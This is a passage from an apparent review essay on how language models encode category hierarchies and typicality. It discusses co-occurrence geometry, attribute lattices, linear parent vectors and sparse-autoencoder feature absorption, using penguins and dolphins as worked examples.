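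The objection also matters for typicality. The method alone makes "teapot", "Tuesday" and "gravel" perfectly equal members of a meaningless category. So when the words used to fit a vector have similar projections, we can't conclude that the model treats them as equally good members. We can only test that with held-out words, examined one at a time.

### Hierarchy from the company words keep

If the arrangement is real, it may arise because words for related things appear near each other in text, as Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. A model that learns these co-occurrence patterns would show the geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchy.

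They start with word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. Write Pᵢ for how common word i is, and Pᵢⱼ for the probability of finding words i and j close together. The strength of their association is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Each entry of M is 0 if two words appear together only as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. Earlier researchers had shown that word2vec learns vectors whose inner products approximately match these entries, so we can roughly predict the geometry from M.

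Nava and Wyart assume that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ [C(d) + εᵢⱼ],

where d is the number of steps between the two words in WordNet, C is a function of that distance alone, and εᵢⱼ covers everything particular to the pair. They then drop εᵢⱼ. In a dump of English Wikipedia, the average association fell off with distance roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), which gives 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps and 0.05 for three.

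This is enough to produce a hierarchy. Suppose the words are "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, through "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal". Each plant word is four steps from each animal word. We can put the predicted associations into a four-by-four table and find its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, measures how much of the variation in the word vectors follows that pattern.

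| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 2.16 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Plants from animals | 2.11 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Flowers from trees | 1.80 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Birds from fish | 1.80 |

The broad split comes before the narrow ones. Nava and Wyart prove a general version of this for regular trees in which every category has two children, and they extend it to other fixed numbers of children. They assume only that association is positive and falls with distance. Exchanging two sibling branches leaves every distance unchanged, and the proof uses this symmetry to show that the patterns must follow the branches.

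In tests on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, the main directions of word2vec-style vectors and of Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predicted ones much better than those of shuffled vectors did. The match was much weaker, though still better than chance, for vectors from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and a small Llama model.

Then they built artificial vectors from the fitted formula alone and applied Park and colleagues' test to them, using separate 70 per cent samples for parents and children. The differences between child and parent vectors were again close to perpendicular to the parents. Held-out members were also separate from random words, though with more scatter than in Gemma. So vectors built from a simple rule about distance can pass the tests that nonsense categories fail.

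Association is symmetric, like closeness, so the table used to make the artificial vectors records nearness in the tree but has no separate entry for "is a". A researcher introduces the direction of the relation by specifying, for the estimator, which words belong to which category. This makes approximate right angles weaker evidence that the model has learned strict subsumption.

Nava and Wyart used distances in the WordNet tree to construct the artificial vectors, so they show that distance-based association is sufficient for the geometry. They don't show that Gemma acquired its geometry this way, and they describe the extension to the training of modern language models as an open problem. Gemma's last step takes inner products with its unembedding vectors, so a bird direction affects the output regardless of how it arose.

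### What happens to a bird in unusual company

Robins and penguins are also equal in the co-occurrence theory if they have matching places in the tree, but here the equality comes from dropping the term εᵢⱼ. Nava and Wyart don't apply their theory to typicality, which would enter through that term.

Suppose, using invented figures, that most bird words appear near other bird words 1.2 times as often as chance predicts, but that "penguin", which writers use alongside "ice", "seal" and "krill", does so only 1.1 times as often. The association with other bird words is then 2 × 0.2/2.2, or about 0.18, for "robin" and 2 × 0.1/2.1, or about 0.10, for "penguin". If the bird vector is the average of the vectors for the other bird words, "penguin" projects onto it only about half as far as "robin".

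A shift like this doesn't necessarily disturb the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart point out that small fluctuations mostly mix splits at the same level and leave the order from broad to narrow intact. Plants can remain well separated from animals, and birds from fish, while some birds project further than others. So evidence for the tree as a whole is compatible with a gradient among the members of a category.

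Park and colleagues expect the scatter to have no preferred direction, like noise. If co-occurrence shapes the vectors instead, held-out words that seldom appear near other members should project less far than the rest. Someone could test this by comparing each word's projection with its associations in a large body of text. The test would need vectors fitted without the word in question, because an estimator that minimises variance will hide part of the gradient among the words used to fit it.

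Even if the test succeeded, it would show a gradient in the words that members' names appear with, which may differ from a gradient in typicality. The word "chicken" appears in recipes, so the words around it may be unusual for reasons that have little to do with how typical a bird people consider the chicken. Sentences such as "the penguin is a flightless bird" put an atypical member's name near the category name because the member is atypical.

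Pairwise counts are an even poorer guide to defaults. "Penguins can't fly" puts "penguin" near "fly" just as "robins can fly" does for "robin". The counts record both as the same kind of association, so a model that learned only from them could not reliably tell a bird that inherits flight from one that writers often mention as an exception.

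## What do accounts built on attributes or prototypes do with penguins and dolphins?

Park and colleagues define their category vectors to capture membership alone, without the usual properties of the members. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) instead builds concepts out of attributes, such as having feathers or laying eggs. Penguins are awkward for an account based on attributes because they lack flight, which most birds have. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) gives each parent category a vector that it describes as a prototype for the category's children. Dolphins, which are mammals that look like fish, are awkward for an account based on prototypes.

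### One penguin changes what all birds share

Xiong starts from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory that derives a hierarchy of concepts from a table of objects and attributes. *Non-monotonic Extensions to Formal Concept Analysis via Object Preferences* (Carr, Leisegang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the theory with a table of four animals.

| | Bird | Flies | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere | Antarctic |
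|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penguin | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Orca | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects, called the extent, with a set of attributes, called the intent. The intent contains exactly the attributes that all the objects in the extent share, and the extent contains exactly the objects that have every attribute in the intent.

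To find the concept for "bird", we collect the objects with that attribute, which are the duck, the robin and the penguin. The attributes all three share, being a bird and living in the southern hemisphere, form the concept's intent. If we deleted the penguin's row, the intent would also include flying and living in the northern hemisphere. Living in the southern hemisphere is in the intent only because every bird in the table has that attribute, so a strict rule here is one to which the table contains no exceptions.

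One concept lies below another if its extent is a subset of the other's, or equivalently if its intent contains all of the other's attributes. Any two concepts have a meet, which is the most general concept below both, and a join, which is the most specific concept above both. In the table, the meet of "bird" and "Antarctic" has only the penguin in its extent. An order in which every set of concepts has both a meet and a join is called a complete lattice.

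Xiong suggests that "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" may define "bird". In exact formal concept analysis, this choice excludes penguins and can reverse the hierarchy. If we describe the penguin only as having feathers and laying eggs, its intent (its set of attributes) is a proper subset of the intent of "bird". Concepts with fewer of the same attributes are more general, so "bird" would lie below "penguin". Adding "swims" to the penguin's attributes prevents the reversal, but penguins would still not be birds.

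### Ranking the rows by typicality

Carr and colleagues rank the objects in the table by typicality, much as Giordano and her colleagues rank individuals. Ducks and robins rank above penguins, so the most typical birds all fly, and "birds fly" still holds by default. If we ask about Antarctic birds, only the penguin is left, and we no longer conclude that they fly.

They contrast this with accepting a rule when a large enough share of the objects satisfies it. Two of the three birds in the table fly, so "birds fly" would meet a threshold of 60 per cent. Adding three more species of penguin would reduce the share to a third, and the rule would fail. Under a ranking that puts every penguin below the ducks and robins, the rule holds no matter how many penguins we add.

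Carr and colleagues leave open where the ranking comes from. The table also has a "yes" or "no" in every cell, so it describes the penguin completely and leaves no attributes to inherit. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) adds a version of rational closure, and *Defeasible Reasoning on Concepts* (2024) also adapts the framework of Kraus and colleagues to formal concepts. These are proposals about logic, and Xiong's account of language models doesn't include such a ranking.

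### Attributes as half-spaces

Xiong (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, had already connected formal concept analysis to masked language models, which fill in blanks in a text. The 2026 paper extends the idea to models that predict the next token. Each attribute has a direction d and a cut-off τ, and an object with the vector v has the attribute if

v · d ≥ τ.

The vectors that satisfy this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. Adding an attribute can only shrink this region, so the region for a more specific concept lies inside the region for a more general one.

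Xiong proves that attribute directions with cut-offs always produce a complete lattice. This isn't specific to language models, because cut-offs turn any set of vectors and directions, even random directions, into a table of yeses and noes, and every such table has a lattice. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the lattice resembles the human hierarchy of concepts.

Real vectors don't separate perfectly at a cut-off, so Xiong replaces exact containment with a score.

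### The inclusion score for robins and penguins

Write π_A(m) for the projection of concept A onto the direction for attribute m, averaged over A's vectors. The list of these projections is A's profile, which Xiong scales to length 1. The degree to which A is included in B is

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where both sums run over all the attributes. The function φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in the parent, B. The logistic function σ turns the child's projection into a number between 0 and 1. The score is therefore a weighted average of how well A satisfies B's attributes.

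Suppose there are three attributes: feathers, eggs and flight. Let "bird" and "robin" both have the invented profile (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and let "penguin" have (2/3, 1/3, −2/3). Each profile has length 1.

| Attribute | Weight from "bird" | Robin's value | Penguin's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Eggs | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Flight | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| **Inclusion in "bird"** | | **0.64** | **0.52** |

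Flight keeps its weight in "bird", and the penguin loses part of its score because it can't fly. In the exact theory, the penguin would remove flight from "bird". A bat with the profile (−2/3, −1/3, 2/3) scores 0.48, so the robin, penguin and bat rank in a sensible order. But the gap between the robin's and penguin's scores is more than twice the gap between the penguin's and bat's.

The score therefore behaves like a measure of typicality, though it is meant to represent category inclusion. As in an order embedding, a penguin counts as less of a bird because it can't fly.

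The direction of the relation can also be wrong. With these profiles, the inclusion of "bird" in "penguin" is 0.63, higher than that of "penguin" in "bird". The penguin's negative projection for flight gives that attribute a low weight, so birds' ability to fly lowers the score only slightly. This reversal is a softer form of the one in the exact theory, and giving penguins extra attributes, such as swimming, would again reduce it.

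The score can't exceed about 0.73, because no projection in a profile of length 1 can exceed 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. Even "bird" is included in "bird" only to degree 0.64. The range narrows as the number of attributes grows, because each projection has to be smaller on average. With the 100 attributes that Xiong uses for animals, every score must lie between about 0.47 and 0.53. To get a yes-or-no answer, someone has to choose a cut-off within this range, and that choice determines whether penguins count as birds. Xiong doesn't state which cut-off produced the published results.

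### How well the attributes recover WordNet

Xiong tested the account on five parts of WordNet, the largest being plants and animals. The animal set has 7,342 objects. To get a vector for each one, Xiong ran its names through the model and averaged the vectors at the final layer. The names for "German shepherd", for example, included "alsatian" and "German police dog".

WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a list of them and label every object. The list for animals includes "lays eggs", "live in water" and "fly in the sky". Xiong then looked for a direction that separates objects with an attribute from those without it, and put the cut-off halfway between the averages of the two groups.

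The experiment tested whether the directions and cut-offs could recover GPT-4o's labels, and whether the inclusion score could recover the "is a" order in WordNet. The table gives the F1 scores for animals, with two baselines.

| Task | Model | Xiong's method | Simple averages | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82.5 | 63.7 | 45.3 |
| Attributes | Gemma-7B | 83.2 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
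| Attributes | Mistral-7B | 81.8 | 62.0 | 45.0 |
| "Is a" order | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 66.7 | 47.3 |
| "Is a" order | Gemma-7B | 75.1 | 63.4 | 50.6 |
| "Is a" order | Mistral-7B | 72.1 | 64.9 | 49.3 |

The vectors clearly contain information about attributes, and profiles of attributes partly reflect the hierarchy. When Xiong compared LLaMA-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger models did only slightly better on animals, but they improved more on events and concepts related to cognition.

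The attribute scores measure how well one model's vectors agree with GPT-4o's labels, so errors in the labels distort the scores. If GPT-4o labelled a flightless bird as a flier, a model whose vectors correctly separated it from the fliers would score lower. The yes-or-no labels also can't record that a generic such as "birds fly" allows exceptions. The objects include general categories as well as species, so a labeller has to decide whether "bird" has the attribute of flight, and a yes makes flight a strict attribute of "bird".

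An F1 score of 77 for the order leaves many errors, and it would be useful to know whether they fall on atypical members. If the method missed "penguin is a bird" but found "robin is a bird", this would support an "is a" relation weighted by typicality. If it missed both equally often, the errors would look more like noise. Xiong reports only totals for each part of WordNet, and the appendix doesn't break down the errors by typicality either.

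Xiong also ranked candidate words for the meets and joins of pairs of concepts. The method ranked WordNet's answers higher than the baselines did, but the examples seem to reflect similarity more than logic. For the meet of "horse" and "zebra", which should contain only animals that are both, the top ten terms include "pony", "stallion" and "foal".

The formula for a soft meet doesn't match the exact definition either. The meet of "bird" and "swimmer" should have the attributes of both, as penguins do. But the formula takes the smaller of the two projections for each attribute, so an attribute counts only if the two concepts share it. If "bird" projects strongly onto feathers but not onto swimming, and "swimmer" does the reverse, the result is weak on both attributes.

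### A vector for each parent

Xiong's experiment used vectors from the final layer. Sakata and colleagues look at the middle layers, and their method, linear hierarchical encoding, also works for names that take up several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Their models include Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, released in 2025, and two older Llama models.

They divide a hierarchy into levels and treat each step up as a separate relation, so the step from "dolphin" to "Cetacea" (the group that contains whales and dolphins) differs from the step from "Cetacea" to "mammal". For each step they approximate the model's own computation by a linear map,

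o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the child's vector in a middle layer and o is the parent's vector in a later one. To find W, they measure how small changes in s change o, and average the results over eight examples. They then run the map backwards from the parent:

v = W†(o − b),

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. They average v over the examples with that parent and scale it to length 1. To classify a child with the vector a, they choose the parent whose v has the largest inner product with a.

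Sakata and colleagues describe v as a prototype direction for the parent's children. They obtain it by using the map to carry the vector for the parent's name back into the space of the children. A prototype in the simplest sense would instead be an average of the children's vectors, which they also tried as a baseline.

They also tested whether the vectors affect what the model writes. At every layer, they subtracted the vector for the correct parent from the child's state and added the vector for another parent. The edit counted as a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this switched Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player but failed to switch LeBron James to tennis player.

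The table gives their results for organisms with prompts of the form "X is a Y", averaged over the levels of the hierarchy.

| Model | Correct parent, linear map | Correct parent, average of children | Successful switches, linear map | Successful switches, average of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 47% | 72% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 53% | 80% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 57% | 63% | 46% |
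| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 48% | 47% | 54% |

The linear map's parent vectors identify the right parent much more often than averages of the children do. Sakata and colleagues trained their maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, so the maps must capture something more general than a list of known children.

The interventions are less reliable. With a multiple-choice prompt, the success rate for organisms fell from 80 to 57 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 47 to 12 per cent in Qwen3 14B. Being able to read a parent from a vector therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the same direction to produce its answer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that influence the answer in Qwen3 14B may not be linear.

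### The dolphin that became a fish

In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed a dolphin in Cetacea but chose "fish" instead of "mammal" at the next level up. Every member of Cetacea is a mammal, so the two answers can't both be right in a strict hierarchy.

Nothing in the method prevents this, because each level has its own map and set of parent vectors, and the choice at one level doesn't restrict the choice at the next. In the data on places, for example, the method put the Chinese city of Leping in India but then correctly put it in Eastern Asia, so the second answer can't have come from the first.

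The dolphin's typicality could explain the error if the second step started from the vector for "dolphin". Dolphins are atypical mammals with fins, and a vector that reflects their shape and habitat could lie closer to "fish". This would be a version of the case from conceptual spaces in which an animal's nearest prototype at one level doesn't fit its nearest prototype at the next. If the second step started from the vector for "Cetacea" instead, the error concerns the whole group, and the dolphin's own typicality doesn't explain it. Sakata and colleagues don't say which vector they used.

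The example also doesn't show that Llama classes dolphins as fish. Sakata and colleagues kept only the parent-child links that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. If that test covered the link from Cetacea to mammals, as their description suggests, the model could answer correctly even though the linear readout was wrong. They chose the dolphin to illustrate a kind of error and don't report how common such errors are or whether they affect atypical animals more than typical ones.

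### Filtered items and parts of places

The multiple-choice filter makes sense for their purpose, because it would be odd to look for the encoding of a fact that the model gets wrong. But it is a problem for anyone using the results to study typicality. For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter reduced the organisms at the lowest level from 461 to 389, and the groups one level up from 87 to 48. If models make more mistakes about atypical members, as people do, the filter will have removed a larger share of them. The model would then seem to treat members of a category more equally than it does. Sakata and colleagues don't say which organisms the filter removed.

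They also use the same method for "is a" and "part of". Their data on places has links such as "Osaka is part of Japan", while their data on organisms and people has links such as "Babe Ruth is a baseball player". Both relations are transitive in these hierarchies, but they support different inferences. A penguin is a bird, so it has the backbone that all birds have. Osaka is a part of Japan rather than an instance of it, so it doesn't have an emperor just because Japan has one.

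Their comparison of the domains gives no sign that the models' geometry distinguishes "part of" from "is a". They measured the differences in overall shape between the domains' clouds of parent vectors, using a method that doesn't require matching individual points. The average distance between two of their five hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of nouns from ordinary text. So the hierarchies had broadly similar shapes, even though one of them, the places, has "part of" links. If "part of" and "is a" produce similar shapes, the shape alone can't be evidence of strict subsumption. It may reflect only that some names stand for larger groupings than others.

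The directions differ more. Interventions worked best with a map from the same domain, and often failed with a map from another. This was also true between pairs of "is a" domains, such as people and organisms, so the result doesn't distinguish the two relations.

### Cut-offs, contests and exceptions

Xiong's score needs a cut-off, which may exclude penguins. Sakata and colleagues instead compare candidate parent categories and choose the best match, much like nearest-prototype classification. This method can still place atypical members correctly unless they resemble a competing category, as dolphins resemble fish.

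Accuracy in a contest between categories also doesn't show typicality. A method could place every bird correctly even if the penguin's margin were much smaller than the robin's. To find a typicality gradient, researchers would have to publish the margins and compare them with human ratings. The accuracy figures from Sakata and colleagues don't include the margins.

Xiong's exact regions are nested and so guarantee transitivity, but the soft score doesn't. Take two attributes, "for sitting on" and "found in homes", and give "car seat" the profile (1, 0), "chair" (0.71, 0.71) and "furniture" (0, 1). The score is 0.62 for a car seat as a chair and 0.67 for a chair as furniture, but only 0.58 for a car seat as furniture. With a cut-off of 0.6, the score reproduces the judgements of half of Hampton's students. This might suit a theory of everyday categories, but it conflicts with the claim that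 the score recovers a lattice, since the order in a lattice is always transitive. Competition between parent categories can also break transitivity, as it did for the dolphin.

Neither account contains a mechanism for overriding a default. In Xiong's account, the vector for "penguin" has its own projection onto the direction for flight. If that projection falls below the cut-off, we can conclude that penguins don't fly, but the calculation doesn't involve "bird". The same is true when we conclude that penguins lay eggs. Both conclusions come from stored facts about penguins, so there is no default inherited from "bird" to override.

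Sakata and colleagues don't measure properties, but their interventions could be extended to do so. An experimenter could subtract the vector for "bird" from the state for "penguin", add the one for "fish", and ask whether the animal has feathers and whether it can fly. If the answer about feathers changed along with the category, the model would be deriving at least that property from the parent. If the model's answers described a fish that has feathers and cannot fly, its information about penguins would not depend on the vector for "bird".

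## Why does a feature for a general category sometimes stay silent for one of its members?

In the studies so far, researchers chose the categories first, usually from WordNet, and then looked for a vector for each one. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal states, and it learns a large dictionary of vectors, called features, from which it can rebuild those states. It rewrites a state x as

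x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is the vector of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature in this state, and c is a fixed vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. A dictionary of 65,000 features may use only about 40 of them for a given token. A feature "fires" when its strength is above zero, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the text that makes it fire.

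Containment here depends on which features fire together, rather than on projections and half-spaces as in the earlier accounts. "Penguin" lies inside "bird" if the bird feature fires whenever the penguin feature does. If the bird feature fires for robins and ducks but stays silent for penguins, the model seems to treat penguins as an exception. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that the autoencoder can create such exceptions by itself, an effect they called feature absorption.

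### One active feature is cheaper than two

Suppose the model represents every bird with a unit vector b and adds a perpendicular unit vector p for penguins. The state for a penguin is then b + p, and the state for any other bird is b. The obvious dictionary has one feature for b and one for p, and both fire for a penguin.

Another dictionary rebuilds the same states perfectly with fewer active features. Its penguin feature has the vector b + p, which already contains "bird", so its bird feature fires only for the other birds. The autoencoder computes the bird feature's strength as the dot product of b − p with the state. For a penguin this is (b − p) · (b + p) = 1 − 1 = 0, and for any other bird it is 1.

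| State | Separate features | Penguin feature contains "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Another bird | "Bird" at strength 1 | "Bird" at strength 1 |
| A penguin | "Bird" and "penguin" at strength 1 | "Penguin" at strength 1 |
| Total strength for 90 other birds and 10 penguins | 110 | 100 |

Training penalises active features, so it favours the second dictionary, in which the bird feature does not activate on penguins. The model's own representation of penguins as birds is unchanged.

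Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). If a share q of the states are penguins and a share r are other birds, the average total strength is

q(2 − δ) + r,

which falls steadily as δ rises, while the rebuilding stays perfect. They also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known directions. When the directions appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of them appeared only in the company of another, the feature for the parent stopped firing whenever the child was present.

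Absorption can also be partial, and then it looks like typicality. In one of these experiments, the strength of the parent direction varied slightly between inputs. The parent feature then fired at 1.00 when the parent appeared alone but at only 0.22 when the child was also present, although the parent direction was equally strong in both inputs. A researcher who saw a bird feature fire at 1.00 for robins and 0.22 for penguins might wrongly conclude that the model considers penguins poor examples of birds.

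In another experiment, the child appeared without its parent 5 per cent of the time. The parent feature kept a strength of 0.67 when both were present, so absorption was weaker than when the rule had no exceptions. This makes sense because a penguin feature can include "bird" without error only if penguins are always birds. At least in these artificial data, a parent feature that went completely silent when the child was present was a sign of a strict relation between the two.

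### Words that begin with S

To find absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues needed a category with no exceptions, so they used first letters. "Short" begins with S in any sentence. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word and studied the model's states with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind.

One feature in the third layer seemed to represent "starts with S". It identified such words with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire for "short". A feature that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the main feature usually does.

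They then checked whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature's vector, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model still relied on the information that "short" begins with S, so the exception existed only in the dictionary.

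Their measure of absorption repeats this check for all 26 letters:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's states, to recognise words that begin with the letter.
2. Find the feature or small group of features that best tracks the letter.
3. Collect the words that the probe gets right but for which all these features are silent.
4. Count a word as absorbed if one other feature points at least slightly in the probe's direction and clearly matters most to the model's answer.

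The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe gets right. It probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the main feature still fires weakly or where several features absorb the word together. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in autoencoders with larger dictionaries and in those trained more strongly to use few features.

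A general feature can stop firing for some members of its category when the autoencoder's dictionary is made larger, which is further evidence that the autoencoder causes these gaps. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same small language model of children's stories. With 300 features, one feature fired for female words in general, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, "Lily" and "Sue" had features of their own, and the general feature no longer fired for them.

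### Dictionaries built for hierarchies

Since 2025, researchers have designed several autoencoders to avoid such holes. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoder is trained to rebuild the state as well as possible from its first 2,048 features alone, from its first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If the early features include one for "bird" but none for "penguin", a bird feature that was silent for penguins would cause errors when the early features rebuild the state on their own, so training keeps it active.

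A second design uses matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method that Valérie Costa and others adapted in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). It picks the feature that best matches the state, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the feature just chosen. This should suit hierarchies in which the child adds a step at right angles to the parent, but it doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. For the penguin state b + p, the bird feature has an inner product of 1, while an absorbed feature pointing along b + p has an inner product of √2 (about 1.41). If the dictionary contains the absorbed feature, the method will pick it first, and subtracting its contribution leaves no remainder.

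Two other designs build the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives every general feature its own small dictionary of more specific features. The autoencoder uses that small dictionary only if the general feature fires. Two of the researchers behind Park and colleagues' geometry also worked on this design. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows several levels and reassigns inactive child features to new parents during training.

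| Design | Must the parent fire with the child? | Absorption on first letters | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | No, but training encourages it | 0.05, against 0.49 for a standard design | Bussmann and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B |
| Matching pursuit | No | Clearly worse than a standard design | Cao and colleagues, GPT-2 small |
| Small dictionary for each general feature | Yes | Lower than a standard design, and slower to grow with size | Muchane and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B |
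| Tree | Yes | About level with Matryoshka, and better than a standard design | Cao and colleagues, GPT-2 small |

The Matryoshka figures are for dictionaries that use 40 features per token on average. Despite the improvement, the Matryoshka dictionary explained less of the variance in the model's states than the standard one (70 per cent compared with 72 per cent) and took about 50 per cent longer to train. All these tests used small models, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so we don't know the rates for current large models.

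Lower absorption doesn't make a dictionary better evidence about strict and default relations. In the last two designs of the table, a child feature cannot fire without its parent. This strictness is built into the design, much as it is built into WordNet's links. Even if the model did treat some penguins as non-birds, these dictionaries couldn't show a penguin feature firing without a bird feature.

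Two features can also fire together without one being a kind of the other. Cao and colleagues found a feature for times, such as "morning" and "weekdays", that fired weakly whenever a feature for political words such as "Republican" fired. The usual test would therefore classify Republicans as a kind of time. Another feature fired on a fifth of all tokens without any clear meaning, so it passed as the parent of many unrelated features. To exclude such cases, they also require the vectors of both parent and child to point towards the child's concept. Even a sensible pair may express "part of" rather than "is a", as "Stanford" under "Bay Area" does in one of Muchane and colleagues' examples.

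So unrelated features can pass the usual test, and absorption can make a true parent and child fail it.

### Do the holes follow typicality or frequency?

In Chanin and colleagues' formula, absorption reduces the loss by δ for every penguin in the data, so the total reduction grows with the number of penguins and doesn't depend on how typical they are of birds. Common members should therefore be the first to get features of their own and leave holes in the parent feature. If holes reflected typicality, they would appear mainly for atypical members, such as penguins.

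The penguin is a poor test case because it is atypical but not especially rare. A better test would compare a common, typical bird such as the eagle with a rarer, atypical one such as the emu. The bird feature should be silent for eagles if frequency matters most, and for emus if typicality does.

None of these studies reports such a comparison. The published examples suggest that typical members can fall into holes too, since "Lily" and "Sue" are ordinary girls' names and "short" is an ordinary word. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate absorption, so we can't infer from them how holes are distributed.

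Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, come closer to the right material because they study WordNet families such as fruits in the small model Pythia-160m. They use "absorption" for a different effect, in which one shared feature replaces the features of all the children. Suppose that k children are active at once, that each active feature adds a penalty of λ, and that leaving out one child's distinctive part adds a penalty of α². The total penalty is then kλ with separate child features and λ + kα² with a single parent feature. The parent feature gives the lower total if λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

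This threshold worked in artificial data, but their preregistered test on the real model failed. The test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the estimated threshold and absorption, and they found +0.41, which they traced largely to differences in family size. They then developed a measure based on the vectors in the dictionary, which gave the predicted pattern on new families. This measure describes whole families, so it can't show whether apples or olives are more likely to be missing. They also acknowledge that they didn't jointly match their families for word frequency, the length of the feature vectors, depth in the hierarchy and similarity of wording. A study of typicality would need the same controls.

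### Telling a real exception from a hole

When a bird feature is silent for penguins, several checks can show whether the cause is absorption or the way the model represents penguins.

| Check | If the cause is absorption | If the model doesn't represent penguins as birds |
|---|---|---|
| Train a "bird" probe on other birds and apply it to penguins | It classifies penguins as birds | It doesn't |
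| Examine the other features that fire for penguins | At least one contains the bird direction | None contains much of it |
| Remove the bird direction from those features | The model treats penguins less like birds | Little changes |
| Train a smaller dictionary or a Matryoshka one | The hole tends to close | The bird feature stays silent |

No single check is enough. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the third check intervenes on the model. Dictionaries also vary between training runs, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that even Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same features will reappear, so the last check needs several runs. The comparison should also include typical birds that are as common as penguins in the training text. If the bird feature stays silent for them just as often, typicality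 isn't the explanation.

These checks concern membership. A default such as "birds fly" needs a separate test on flight, because a feature for flying things may be silent for two very different reasons. It may be silent for robins because the robin feature has absorbed flight, and silent for penguins because penguins don't fly. To tell them apart, we can add up how much *all* the active features contribute to the flight direction:

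total = f₁(d₁ · u) + f₂(d₂ · u) + …,

where u is the flight direction. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the bird vector had a flight readout of +2 and the penguin's offset one of −5. The total for a robin with the ordinary readout is then +2, whether or not the flight feature itself fires, while the total for a penguin is −3. Chanin and colleagues suggest a similar calculation as a cheaper way to measure absorption, and it has the advantage of working in every layer.

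A negative total for penguins could still come from a stored fact. The invented kind of bird suggested earlier avoids this problem. It also avoids absorption, because the dictionary has no feature for that species that could absorb "bird" or "flies". An experimenter could first tell the model only that the animal is a bird, check that the total for flight rises, and then add that it is a flightless kind of bird. If the model handles this as a default, the total for flight should fall while the total for "bird" stays the same.

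## Do model representations record how typical a member is?

If a model's vectors encode typicality, some measure calculated from them should rank birds roughly as people do, with robins above penguins. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 40 models in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They concluded that models capture which category an item belongs to but largely miss how typical it is.

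This could mean that the models have a strict "is a", with a boundary around each category and no ranking inside it, or that the ranking exists and the measure didn't detect it.

### Sorting items into categories

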